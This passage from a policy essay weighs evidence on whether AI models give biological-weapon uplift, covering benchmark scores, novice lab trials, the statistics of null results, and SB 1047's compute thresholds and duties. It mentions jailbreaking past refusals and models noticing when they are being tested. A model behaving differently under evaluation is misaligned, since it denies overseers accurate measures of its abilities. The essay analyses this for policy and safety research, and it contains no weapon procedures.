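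The firmer ratings rest largely on tests of the model alone, not on evidence that people make weapons, or harmless substitutes for them, more successfully with a model. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved biology organizations, shows how such a judgment works. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the two models have identical parameters, but GPT-Rosalind-6 refuses fewer questions.

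OpenAI gave both models a test of knowledge about biological risk, developed with Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that designed the tasks for OpenAI's 2024 trial. When scored on their most common answer out of 32 attempts, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3 percent right and GPT-6 Astra got 63.3 percent. Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions and Rosalind 9.4 percent. OpenAI's guideline for High ability on this test is 80 percent. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability safety training may be hiding. With refusals counted this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 percent on this test and passed the guideline on three of four tests.

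The adjustment is sensible, since someone who steals the model or is skilled at jailbreaking might get past its refusals. But it still takes several inferences to get from the score to an attack, and OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine a model's capacity for biological harm.

The harder forecast in Wiener's letter, about novel pathogens, has so far been less accurate. Anthropic gave experts 16 hours to work with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or one about rare-earth elements. In the results Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that matching the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days,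 compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

OpenAI got a similar result when it invited two leading pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. Turner quotes their finding that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

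It is hard to say how far these models are from the next threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among that year's policy changes, so "not reached" in September may not mean what it did in earlier cards. Mowshowitz, who worries a good deal about AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its conclusion. *Propaganda or Science* had made the same complaint earlier.

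By then companies were also reporting suspected misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Most uplift studies had tested novices rather than trained scientists, and the announcement does not establish how much Claude had helped the people it blocked.

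### Fewer errors, on paper

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions from virology research and laboratory work, is the most direct check on Esvelt's reasoning about errors. Scores have climbed steeply since late 2023. In SecureBio's assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent, almost three times the expert baseline of 21.6 percent. Esvelt's 2024 description of chatbots as error-prone advisers no longer applies to a model that performs this well.

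SecureBio left out the questions the model refused, so the score measures what the model knows and not what an ordinary user could get from it. The model also got about four in ten of the remaining questions wrong. Small differences between scores deserve little weight because scores depend on how the test is run. Infobae reported that OpenAI had to lower GPT-6 Astra's published result on another SecureBio test from 61.6 to 59.2 percent after it emerged that Astra was the only model that had been able to search the web.

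Progress also hasn't been steady from one release to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points in virology, but it did worse on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge, and was slightly worse at evading DNA screening. SecureBio found no distinct step change. The premise that abilities rise with each generation holds poorly over three months, but it holds well over three years, which is enough for an argument about legislation.

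Brent and McKelvey think the danger arrived much earlier. They report that three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave them accurate guidance in conversation for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person toward a weapon. If they are right, the reassuring findings of January 2024 no longer held by the end of that year. But their conversations had no control group, and they knew enough to tell good guidance from bad. They showed that the models could give correct instructions, which is necessary for uplift but not sufficient.

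Novices in the Active Site trial, by contrast, got no significant help in the laboratory from mid-2025 chatbots. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that the novices were not held back only by a lack of hands-on skill. Future models will not supply that skill, but they can give more accurate advice. To the extent that bad advice explains the trial's result, the result should not hold for better models.

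### Size as a stand-in for danger

A law for models that do not exist yet cannot name them, so Wiener identified them by training computation and cost. The objection is that these figures measure what a developer spent rather than what the model can do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had admitted in June 2024 that the error could go either way. Better data and design might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm, it said, while models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be completely harmless, leaving little point in testing them rigorously once far larger ones existed. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's figure, which suggests that no one knew much about where the danger began.

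Later models provided examples of the objection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna, all of which OpenAI treated as High in biology. Terra and Luna might still have fallen under SB 1047, since a low price for users does not prove a low training cost. Llama 3.1 is a clearer case. Meta put its training at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half of California's threshold, so if Brent and McKelvey are right about that model, the bill would have missed it. Meta also could not recall the model, because it was open-weight.

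Specialized models are smaller still. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that models trained on genetic sequences had helped design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed *E. coli*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively lightweight model can do such work if its developers tune it on the right biological data. These viruses infect only bacteria, as the host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) pointed out, and using such models well takes expertise. The models may therefore make skilled attackers more dangerous without creating many new attackers, but a threshold of $100 million would still exempt them.

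Training computation also doesn't measure what happens to a model afterward. GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra have the same parameters but will answer very different numbers of dangerous questions. The committee's analysts worried about the same problem with fine-tuning. Leaked figures, which they considered roughly right, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). According to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training data. The analysts doubted that an original developer could guarantee that a model would stay safe through every modification up to the bill's much larger fine-tuning threshold.

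The bill's defenders reasonably answered that the threshold decided who had to run tests, not whether a model was dangerous. Before training begins, a developer has no model to test but knows roughly how much computation it will use. Wiener said the bill focused on the largest models intentionally, because they had "the greatest potential for both benefit and harm". The threshold also spared the vast majority of developers. For general-purpose models, focusing on the largest is a sensible bet, since new abilities have tended to appear first in the most expensive ones.

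As the bill's opponents had complained in their June letter, later models of equal ability cost less and can fall below the $100 million threshold. The committee's analysts noted that the legislature might have to act again if a 10^26 model came to cost less than that and proved dangerous. SB 1047 would probably have covered the first general-purpose model with a given ability but not its cheaper successors.

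These points don't weaken the argument that legislators should write rules for future models. They do suggest that legislators should use a model's size only to decide who must test, and base the duties on the test results, so the law's effectiveness would depend on how good the tests are.

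## The second reply: a null result in a weak model does not show safety

The second reply is often stated as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," which is false if taken literally. Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find the thing had it been there. Finding no cat after searching a whole house is good evidence that there is no cat, while finding none after a glance through the front door is much weaker evidence.

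The slogan also combines two claims that need separate support, because a skeptic can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that RAND and OpenAI tested too few people to rule out uplift even from the chatbots they studied. The second is that even if both had tested thousands of people and ruled out any uplift from those chatbots, nobody could assume the same of models released two years later.

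### What RAND's twelve teams could rule out

A p-value does not show how large an effect a study could have missed. For that a reader needs a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that the data do not contradict. Mouton and colleagues printed no intervals, but they did print every team's score. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups are equally scattered, reproduces their published results from those scores. The same calculation gives these intervals:

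| Compared with internet-only teams | Difference in viability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM A | +0.12 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| LLM B | −0.56 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Both models pooled | −0.22 | −1.2 to +0.8 |

(A quicker estimate from the p-values alone, using the normal distribution, gives −1.3 to +1.6 for LLM A and −1.5 to +0.4 for LLM B. With four teams in a group, that makes the study look more precise than it was.)

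The LLM A result provides almost no reassurance, because the scores are consistent with the chatbot making the plans much better or much worse. The internet-only teams averaged 3.5 on the nine-point scale, where 3 means significant flaws and 4 means multiple flaws. The chatbot could have raised that average by 2.0 points to 5.5, between "several modest flaws" and "only minor flaws", or lowered it by 1.8 points to 1.7, which is close to hopeless.

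LLM B's interval, by contrast, excludes any benefit above half a point, so an advocate who claims that the RAND study showed nothing is wrong about one of the two models. But this result depends on only eight teams, and one unusual team can shift it. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario was the only one of the 15 teams to spend the first page of its plan disputing the premise it had been given. Mouton and colleagues suspected that this team had underperformed, which would have made both models look more helpful than they were.

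Their estimate that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point is less reassuring than it sounds. With the two models pooled, 1.0 is about the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant. If the true effect were 1.0, the observed difference would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time, so the study had only about 50 percent power to detect it. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent, which this study reached only for a true effect of about 1.4 points. For an effect of half a point, its power was about 17 percent.

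OpenAI's trial had more participants, but it made 50 comparisons across five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant. A Bonferroni correction for all 50 would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 biologists in each group, the trial would then have had 80 percent power only for a true effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 at the ordinary threshold. With an effect that large, the average biologist with GPT-4 would outscore nearly nine in ten of those without it. The correction reduced the risk of false alarms but made the trial more likely to miss real effects, which is an odd choice for a trial meant to give early warning.

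### How far a null result should move anyone

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives real uplift, then reads a null result from a study with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 30 percent chance of detecting real uplift. If the study were run on 1,000 such models, it would miss 140 of the 200 that give uplift and correctly return a null result for 760 of the 800 that do not. About 16 percent of those 900 null results would come from models that do give uplift, so the legislator should lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 16.

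With 90 percent power, the study would miss only 20 of the 200 models that give uplift. Those 20 would be among 780 null results, so after a null result the legislator should lower the estimated chance of uplift from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

In general, a null result multiplies the odds of uplift by

(1 − power) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate).

The multiplier is 0.74 for the weak study and about 0.11 for the strong one. If a study's power were as low as its false-positive rate, the multiplier would be 1 and the null result would be worthless. A null result is stronger evidence when the study has more power, and power depends on the size of the effect. Someone who started out thinking there was a 20 percent chance that chatbots improved attack plans by 1.4 points should have lowered that to about 5 percent after reading Mouton and colleagues. The figure would be about 12 percent for an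 improvement of 1.0 point and 18 percent for half a point. ITIF and other skeptics could fairly say that the study counted against a large effect. But "no evidence of uplift" leaves out the word "large", and the disagreement is mostly about smaller effects.

### Errors that more volunteers would not fix

A larger sample reduces only random error. If something about a study systematically hides or exaggerates uplift, adding volunteers will not correct it.

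A model's refusals can hide uplift. In OpenAI's trial, an automated count found refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the biologists'. Mouton and colleagues did not test any model with its guardrails removed. OpenAI's marking scheme may also have hidden some uplift. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it, so, as Walsh noted, one early mistake could leave someone with about the same score as a person who had got nothing right. The results would then not have shown any help GPT-4 gave with the later steps. A newer problem, according to Transformer, is that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their answers may not reflect what they can do.

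Volunteers may also be poor at getting help out of a model. The best evidence comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models from 2025 were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models often did better on their own than the novices did with them. The novices were therefore not getting all the help the models could give, and a determined attacker might learn to get more.

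Other features of these studies exaggerate uplift. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and that people using the internet did not always record every detail they found. Some of the gain in completeness may just have come from writing more down. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. There were also few novices. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tests, alternating between working with and without a model, and 47 people with scientific training and some programming experience did the longer tasks.

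It is harder to tell how RAND's limits on sources affected the result. Its teams could not use the dark web, printed material or anything in a language other than English. These limits made the chatbots look more useful if the excluded sources would mainly have helped the internet-only teams, but less useful if a chatbot would have helped people make sense of those sources.

The most important limitation of both January experiments is that they scored writing. A person can write an excellent protocol and still contaminate the cultures, so written tests will usually overstate how much a chatbot helps in practice. They can also miss help that matters only in the laboratory, such as a model working out what went wrong from a photograph of dying cells. Finding out which effect is larger required testing novices in a laboratory, because more careful marking could not settle the question.

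### One measurement is not a trend

Even a perfect trial of GPT-4 would have measured uplift at only one moment. If it had shown beyond doubt that GPT-4 gave no help, a legislator would still need to know how far GPT-4 was from being useful and how quickly models were improving to judge whether the next one would help. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their research "did not measure the distance", and OpenAI did not measure it either.

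The two January studies differed in their tasks, scoring, participants and safeguards, so comparing them does not establish a trend. Establishing one would require repeating the same experiment on successive generations of models.

A skeptic who concludes that GPT-6 will not help because GPT-4 did not is assuming a flat trend, just as advocates assumed a rising one. But advocates wanted a law based on their forecast, so they needed evidence that the trend was rising. They had no repeated trials and relied instead on rising scores on biology tests. Those scores are incomplete evidence because they measure what a model knows, not how much it helps anyone.

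Some later evidence helps to fill the gap. The result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that by 2025 models were helping novices a great deal on written tasks, far more than OpenAI had found with GPT-4, although the tasks were different. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did, and that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. The protocol result measures uplift, but the laboratory result does so only if similar people would have failed without a model.

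Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, largely because the tests could reveal only a limited amount. It still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its stricter safeguards in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", as quoted by Transformer.

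### Novices in a real laboratory

The Active Site trial, whose headline result skeptics could cite in 2026, is the best attempt so far to find out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited the 153 novices from the Boston area (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using chatbots, the researchers randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

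The volunteers then came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and made them pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

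The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before anyone started, was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This is much better evidence for a skeptic than anything from January 2024. Hong and colleagues tested people doing the work, largely removed refusals as an obstacle, and used models from the same generation that had produced a fourfold gain on paper for Zhang and colleagues. Nearly all of that gain disappeared in the laboratory. Participants who used the chatbots more were no more successful at growing cells, and by the end of the trial users thought less of the chatbots than they had in the second week. The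 participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, because they did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

Forecasters also misjudged how hard the work was and how much the models would help. In a survey that accompanied the trial, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks.

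An advocate can start with the same low success rates, which took away much of the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to succeed, but hardly anyone did. By their own calculation, the trial then had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Most of the results outside the main outcome favored the model group, which did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group finished about six days sooner.

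Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that access to chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was 85.5 percent. They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher among people with chatbots than among those without. In its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit Active Site counts 16 steps out of 17 and calls the pattern a positive trend.

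The step counts are less impressive than they look, because nobody reaches the fourth step of a task without passing the third, so an early lead is counted again at each later step. Caution also applies to the significant result for cell culture among people who attended nearly every session (79.7 percent against 62.5, p = 0.025), which was one favorable comparison among many. The pooled estimate is a better reason to believe in a modest benefit, but its range still includes no benefit and some harm.

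Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that mid-2025 chatbots tripled a novice's odds should now put it at about 7 percent, using the earlier formula and the trial's power. A 20 percent chance of a doubling would fall only to about 14 percent. The trial is good evidence against the dramatic version of the warning, in which a chatbot turns an amateur into a competent virologist, but a modest benefit remains quite likely.

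The null result is weaker evidence about later models, which should give less of the bad advice that held novices back. Chatbots helped most when a task called for ordinary step-by-step instructions. They did badly at assembling DNA, where they often gave users the wrong sequences and supplies. Practice with the models may also help, since 40 percent of the participants who had access to them never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. YouTube was popular in both groups, which may mean that novices also needed to see what to do with their hands.

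The natural next step is to repeat the trial with newer models. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, proposed running such trials about every six months. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The earlier laboratory studies that Hong and colleagues knew of had ten participants or fewer, were much shorter, or both, so for now their trial is the only substantial data point on the trend in hands-on uplift.

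### Could any result count against the advocates?

The skeptics' complaint about unfalsifiable forecasts is strong here, because this reply can excuse any null result. Advocates can say that the sample was too small, the volunteers wrote poor prompts, the model refused to answer, or the test used last year's model. The last excuse will always be available. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and another six months passed before the results appeared.

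These excuses become less convincing as null results accumulate. A single null result from a study with 30 percent power lowers a 20 percent belief only to 16 percent. Three independent ones about the same model would lower it to 9 percent, so an advocate cannot dismiss each as weak and ignore their combined effect. Most of the excuses can also be tested. If refusals had been hiding a large benefit in RAND's exercise, removing the classifiers should have helped reveal it. Hong and colleagues removed them, gave their volunteers some training as well, and still did not find a large benefit. That makes refusals a less convincing explanation for the earlier null result.

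People who worry about AI and biology changed their minds at least a little in response. Righetti wrote that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a much narrower range once people had seen the trial's results and one another's predictions. The same forecasters had said that if a future trial found that models multiplied novices' success by five, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double.

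Skeptics can make their position just as hard to refute. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the tests as having a "weird one-directionality" because a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. When a model passes, critics can say that the test was only a quiz, a plan, or a laboratory exercise with harmless materials. The essay's point about failure also counts against the slogan this reply began with. If a model cannot answer basic questions about virology, it almost certainly cannot teach the subject, and this can be established without recruiting 153 volunteers. GPT-4 had not failed in that way, since it could answer many of the questions. The doubt was over whether its answers helped people.

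So both sides should say in advance what results would change their minds. Righetti said a gain of 15 percentage points in a future trial would help show what AI meant for biosecurity. The experts had wrongly forecast the same gain. The 2026 trial already counts against an effect that large for mid-2025 chatbots, since the top of its interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17 percent with a model, roughly 11 points above the internet group.

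The same kind of trial, run with the best current models, could produce a result that should count against the advocates. The models would need working tools and no safeguards, and the volunteers would need enough practice to use them well. If about 7 percent of the internet group again succeeded, roughly 100 people in each group would give 90 percent power to detect a gain of 15 percentage points. After a null result, advocates should accept that those models do not give novices substantial help in the laboratory. If the null results continued for two or three generations of models while scores on biology tests kept rising, advocates would also have to stop using those scores to predict uplift, and would lose the main support for their forecast about novices. The worry about trained scientists would remain. Testing it requires separate experiments, which Righetti expects to be much harder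 to run.

The Active Site trial cost only $1.9 million, and Righetti says skilled staff are harder to find than funds. Smaller effects also take larger trials to detect. Detecting a doubling of that 7 percent success rate with the same power would take 350 to 400 people in each group, and detecting an increase of a tenth would be beyond any realistic trial. Some advocates would still want a law if AI made a catastrophic attack only a tenth more likely. No uplift study will count for or against them, so their case has to rest on how bad the attack would be and how little the law would cost.

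## The third reply: whether duties triggered by tests are cheap if the danger never appears

Safety advocates did not have to win the argument about uplift to justify a rule that would cost almost nothing if the skeptics were right. Such a rule would require developers to test each new model for dangerous abilities and, if the tests found any, to put expensive safeguards in place before releasing it. If no model ever had such abilities, developers would pay only for the tests. People who disagreed completely about the danger could support the same rule, since each side would expect it to lead to the outcome they thought right.

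This reply is about C, the cost side of the inequality in the burden-of-proof argument, and offers no evidence that AI makes an attack more likely. It rests on the claims that a cheap precaution needs less evidence than an expensive one, which is true, and that duties triggered by tests are cheap, which depends on the tests and on the wording of the law.

### If-then commitments

The idea is older than SB 1047. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the organization's earlier name, ARC Evals, describes a promise in which a developer states which model abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and which would oblige it to stop until the protections improve. One of METR's examples is a model that could walk would-be terrorists through biology protocols. The developer would have to keep users from getting this help and prevent theft of the model's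 parameters. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would not release the model, even to its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would secure the parameters as well as it could and build no more such models until its security improved.

METR wanted these policies to appeal both to people who favored a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if tests found a dangerous ability and continue if the worries "were overblown". METR said this would work only if the tests were accurate enough, and it was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warnings without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

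On September 13, 2024, two weeks after California's legislature passed SB 1047, Holden Karnofsky published *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), which explained if-then commitments, an idea he had helped to develop in 2023, to a wider audience. Under such a commitment, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they are not ready. Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, or regulators can enforce them. Karnofsky's main example of X is the ability to advise an attacker so well that the attacker has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. People who think this ability is very far off, if it ever emerges, might expect the commitment to amount to "little beyond running evaluations".

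Karnofsky said that whether such a rule's benefits outweighed its drawbacks would depend on which weapons counted as catastrophic and how much risk they posed. For the rest of his example, he assumed a version whose benefits did, without claiming to have shown it. Many of SB 1047's opponents would have disputed that assumption.

### The "science fiction" argument

Advocates made the point more bluntly in the fight over the bill. Bengio and three other professors answered investors who had called the bill's dangers science fiction. "If the risks are really science fiction," they wrote, "then companies should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them." A week later, according to Courthouse News, Wiener asked why opponents who called the bill "sci-fi" would fight something they believed was fiction, and answered that they knew the threat was real.

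Both versions assume that accountability costs nothing if the risk is imaginary. But a company that doesn't believe in a risk can still object to a law that requires a written protocol and a yearly audit for it. Wiener's version also wrongly treats opposition as an admission that the risk is real. The cost of complying explains the opposition just as well, without guessing what opponents secretly believed.

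The professors' argument works better for liability than for duties imposed in advance. A company pays damages only if a catastrophe happens, so a company that is sure its model cannot cause one should expect to pay little. Protocols, audits and signed statements cost money whether or not the model is dangerous. How far the argument applied to SB 1047 therefore depended on how many of the bill's duties a developer could avoid by showing that its model was harmless.

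### How the bill moved away from test-first rules

As introduced in February 2024, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) came close to an if-then rule. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications.

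A developer could make this determination before training if the new model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than an already cleared model, or than a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capability. Otherwise, the developer had to secure the model, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model, and it could make the determination then if the tests ruled out a hazardous capability. The company with the most capable model would thus have had the full set of duties for a while, and companies with weaker models could have relied on its result.

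The developer of a cleared model would still have had to file a certificate explaining the decision to clear it, report safety incidents and periodically reconsider its safeguards. If it sold access to the model, it would also have had to publish a uniform price list, a requirement unrelated to biological weapons. Clearance would not have protected a developer that had overlooked a foreseeable risk, such as one that a rival or an official testing body had identified before the model's release.

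The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill early. In April it called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and wrote that developers would have to make a positive safety determination before they started training (CalChamber, 2024). The February text had required them only to find out whether they *could* make one. By April 16, senators had renamed the determination the limited duty exemption, and the California Legislature's amended text allowed developers to decide whether a model qualified instead of requiring them to.

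The chamber still objected. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to know whether a model qualified before training it, but could only find out by training it. The committee agreed that asking developers to assess a model that did not yet exist was confusing, and in June it removed the exemption.

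The chamber had a fair complaint about the assessment before training, but it was wrong to say that developers were trapped. They could train without the exemption, under the bill's ordinary duties, and test afterward. The definition the committee struck out still allowed an exemption under either subdivision (a) or subdivision (c), and in the February text subdivision (c) covered tests after training. The committee could have kept that part and deleted only the assessment before training.

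The committee's other reason, which explains why it went further, was that the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so exempting some of them completely made little sense. That amounts to rejecting the test-first argument. An exemption also had a weakness, because a company with a lot of money at stake would have been judging its own model. But the result was odd, because the state's largest business lobby had complained about a clause that could have spared harmless models most of the bill's duties, and the committee responded by removing the clause and keeping the duties.

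| Version | How a harmless model could escape most duties | What its developer still owed |
|---|---|---|
| February, as introduced | Positive safety determination, before or after training | A certificate, incident reports, periodic re-evaluation and a public price list |
| June, after the committee's amendments | No way out | Security, shutdown capability, a protocol, a risk assessment, a yearly certificate and, from 2028, an accredited auditor's approval before release |
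| August, final text | No way out | Similar core duties under a standard of reasonable care, with an outside audit every year from 2026 |

The August amendments, many of them similar to what Anthropic had suggested, made the bill milder in other ways. They replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and removed the penalty of perjury and the price lists. They did not restore the exemption.

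### What a harmless model would have owed in the final bill

Under the final text passed by the California Legislature, the developer of a covered model would have had to secure it, build the shutdown capability and write the protocol before anyone could test the model. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol. These duties would have applied even if every test showed the model to be useless to an attacker.

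The developer had to assess the model's risks before release, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Within 30 days of putting the model to use, it had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to describe the harms the model might cause, the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the signing officer had checked compliance.

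Every year that the model remained in use, the developer had to provide a new statement, review its protocol, undergo an independent audit and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. It also had to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations, with monthly updates to anyone who used it.

Some duties would have been lighter for a harmless model. The bill required security "appropriate in light of the risks" and "appropriate safeguards", so a developer with good evidence of harmlessness could have done less. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would not have applied at all. That ban was potentially the most expensive part of the bill for a commercial developer, and it still depended on the developer's assessment. The final bill therefore had an if-then rule for withholding a model,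 but nearly all its other duties were triggered by the model's size.

One supporter's account suggests that much of the bill's benefit would have come from the duties based on size. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) argues that the bill would mainly have added transparency to existing law. A company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe could already expect to lose in court, but the bill would have let outsiders see its safety plan and audit reports beforehand and press it to improve them. If this is right, supporters could not have cut the costs for harmless models without giving up much of what they wanted.

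Transparency also has some value if the danger never appears. Skeptics had complained that Anthropic published warnings without the data behind them. Redacted protocols and audit reports would not have given skeptics everything they wanted, but those who expected the tests to find nothing had some reason to want auditors to check the results.

### An example with invented numbers

Neither the professors' letter nor the opponents' letter includes an estimate of what compliance would cost. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" and gave three reasons, but none was a cost estimate. The following figures are therefore invented, only to show how the parts fit together.

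Suppose that testing a model costs $2 million, that a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, and that a false alarm costs $20 million in delay. The average cost for a harmless model is then

$2 million + (0.05 × $20 million) = $3 million.

The lowest damage figure in SB 1047's definition of critical harm is $500 million. The rule breaks even on a harm of that size if it lowers the harm's probability by 0.6 percentage points (3 ÷ 500).

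The $2 million is at least the right order of magnitude for a serious experiment, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. The total would also be less than 3 percent of the computing bill for any newly trained model that the law covered. But the money could still be wasted, because the rule would have to lower the chance of harm by 0.6 percentage points per model to break even, which is a large reduction. Suppose the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and the safeguards then prevent half of the harm. The rule would remove 40 percent of the risk, so it would break even only if the model had at least a 1.5 percent chance of causing the harm without the rule. A skeptic who put that chance at one in 1,000 should still oppose the rule.

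Harmless models may also greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If developers test 20 harmless models for every dangerous one, the harmless ones cost $60 million in total. To justify that expense, the rule would have to lower the dangerous model's chance of causing a $500 million harm by 12 percentage points, before counting the cost of that model's safeguards.

The answer is very different for a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. A $3 million rule then breaks even if it lowers the probability of the pandemic by three in a million. If the rule removes 40 percent of the risk, the initial probability only has to be about one in 130,000. So for biological weapons, the rule looks worthwhile mostly because the possible harm is so large, and its low cost matters less than the "science fiction" argument implies. Skeptics can repeat their earlier objection that a large enough harm would justify restricting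 almost anything.

The result is also sensitive to the assumptions about false alarms and paperwork:

| Assumption changed | Average cost for a harmless model | Reduction in the chance of a $500 million harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 0.6 points |
| Audits and paperwork add $1 million a year for three years | $6 million | 1.2 points |
| Half of harmless models set off a false alarm | $12 million | 2.4 points |
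| A false alarm costs $200 million | $12 million | 2.4 points |
| Half set off a false alarm, at $200 million each | $102 million | 20.4 points |

In the last case, the tests account for only $2 million of the $102 million. The claim that a skeptic who is right pays only for the tests is true if false alarms are rare, but if false alarms are common, the skeptic also pays for most of the safeguards.

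### Tests that cannot clear a model

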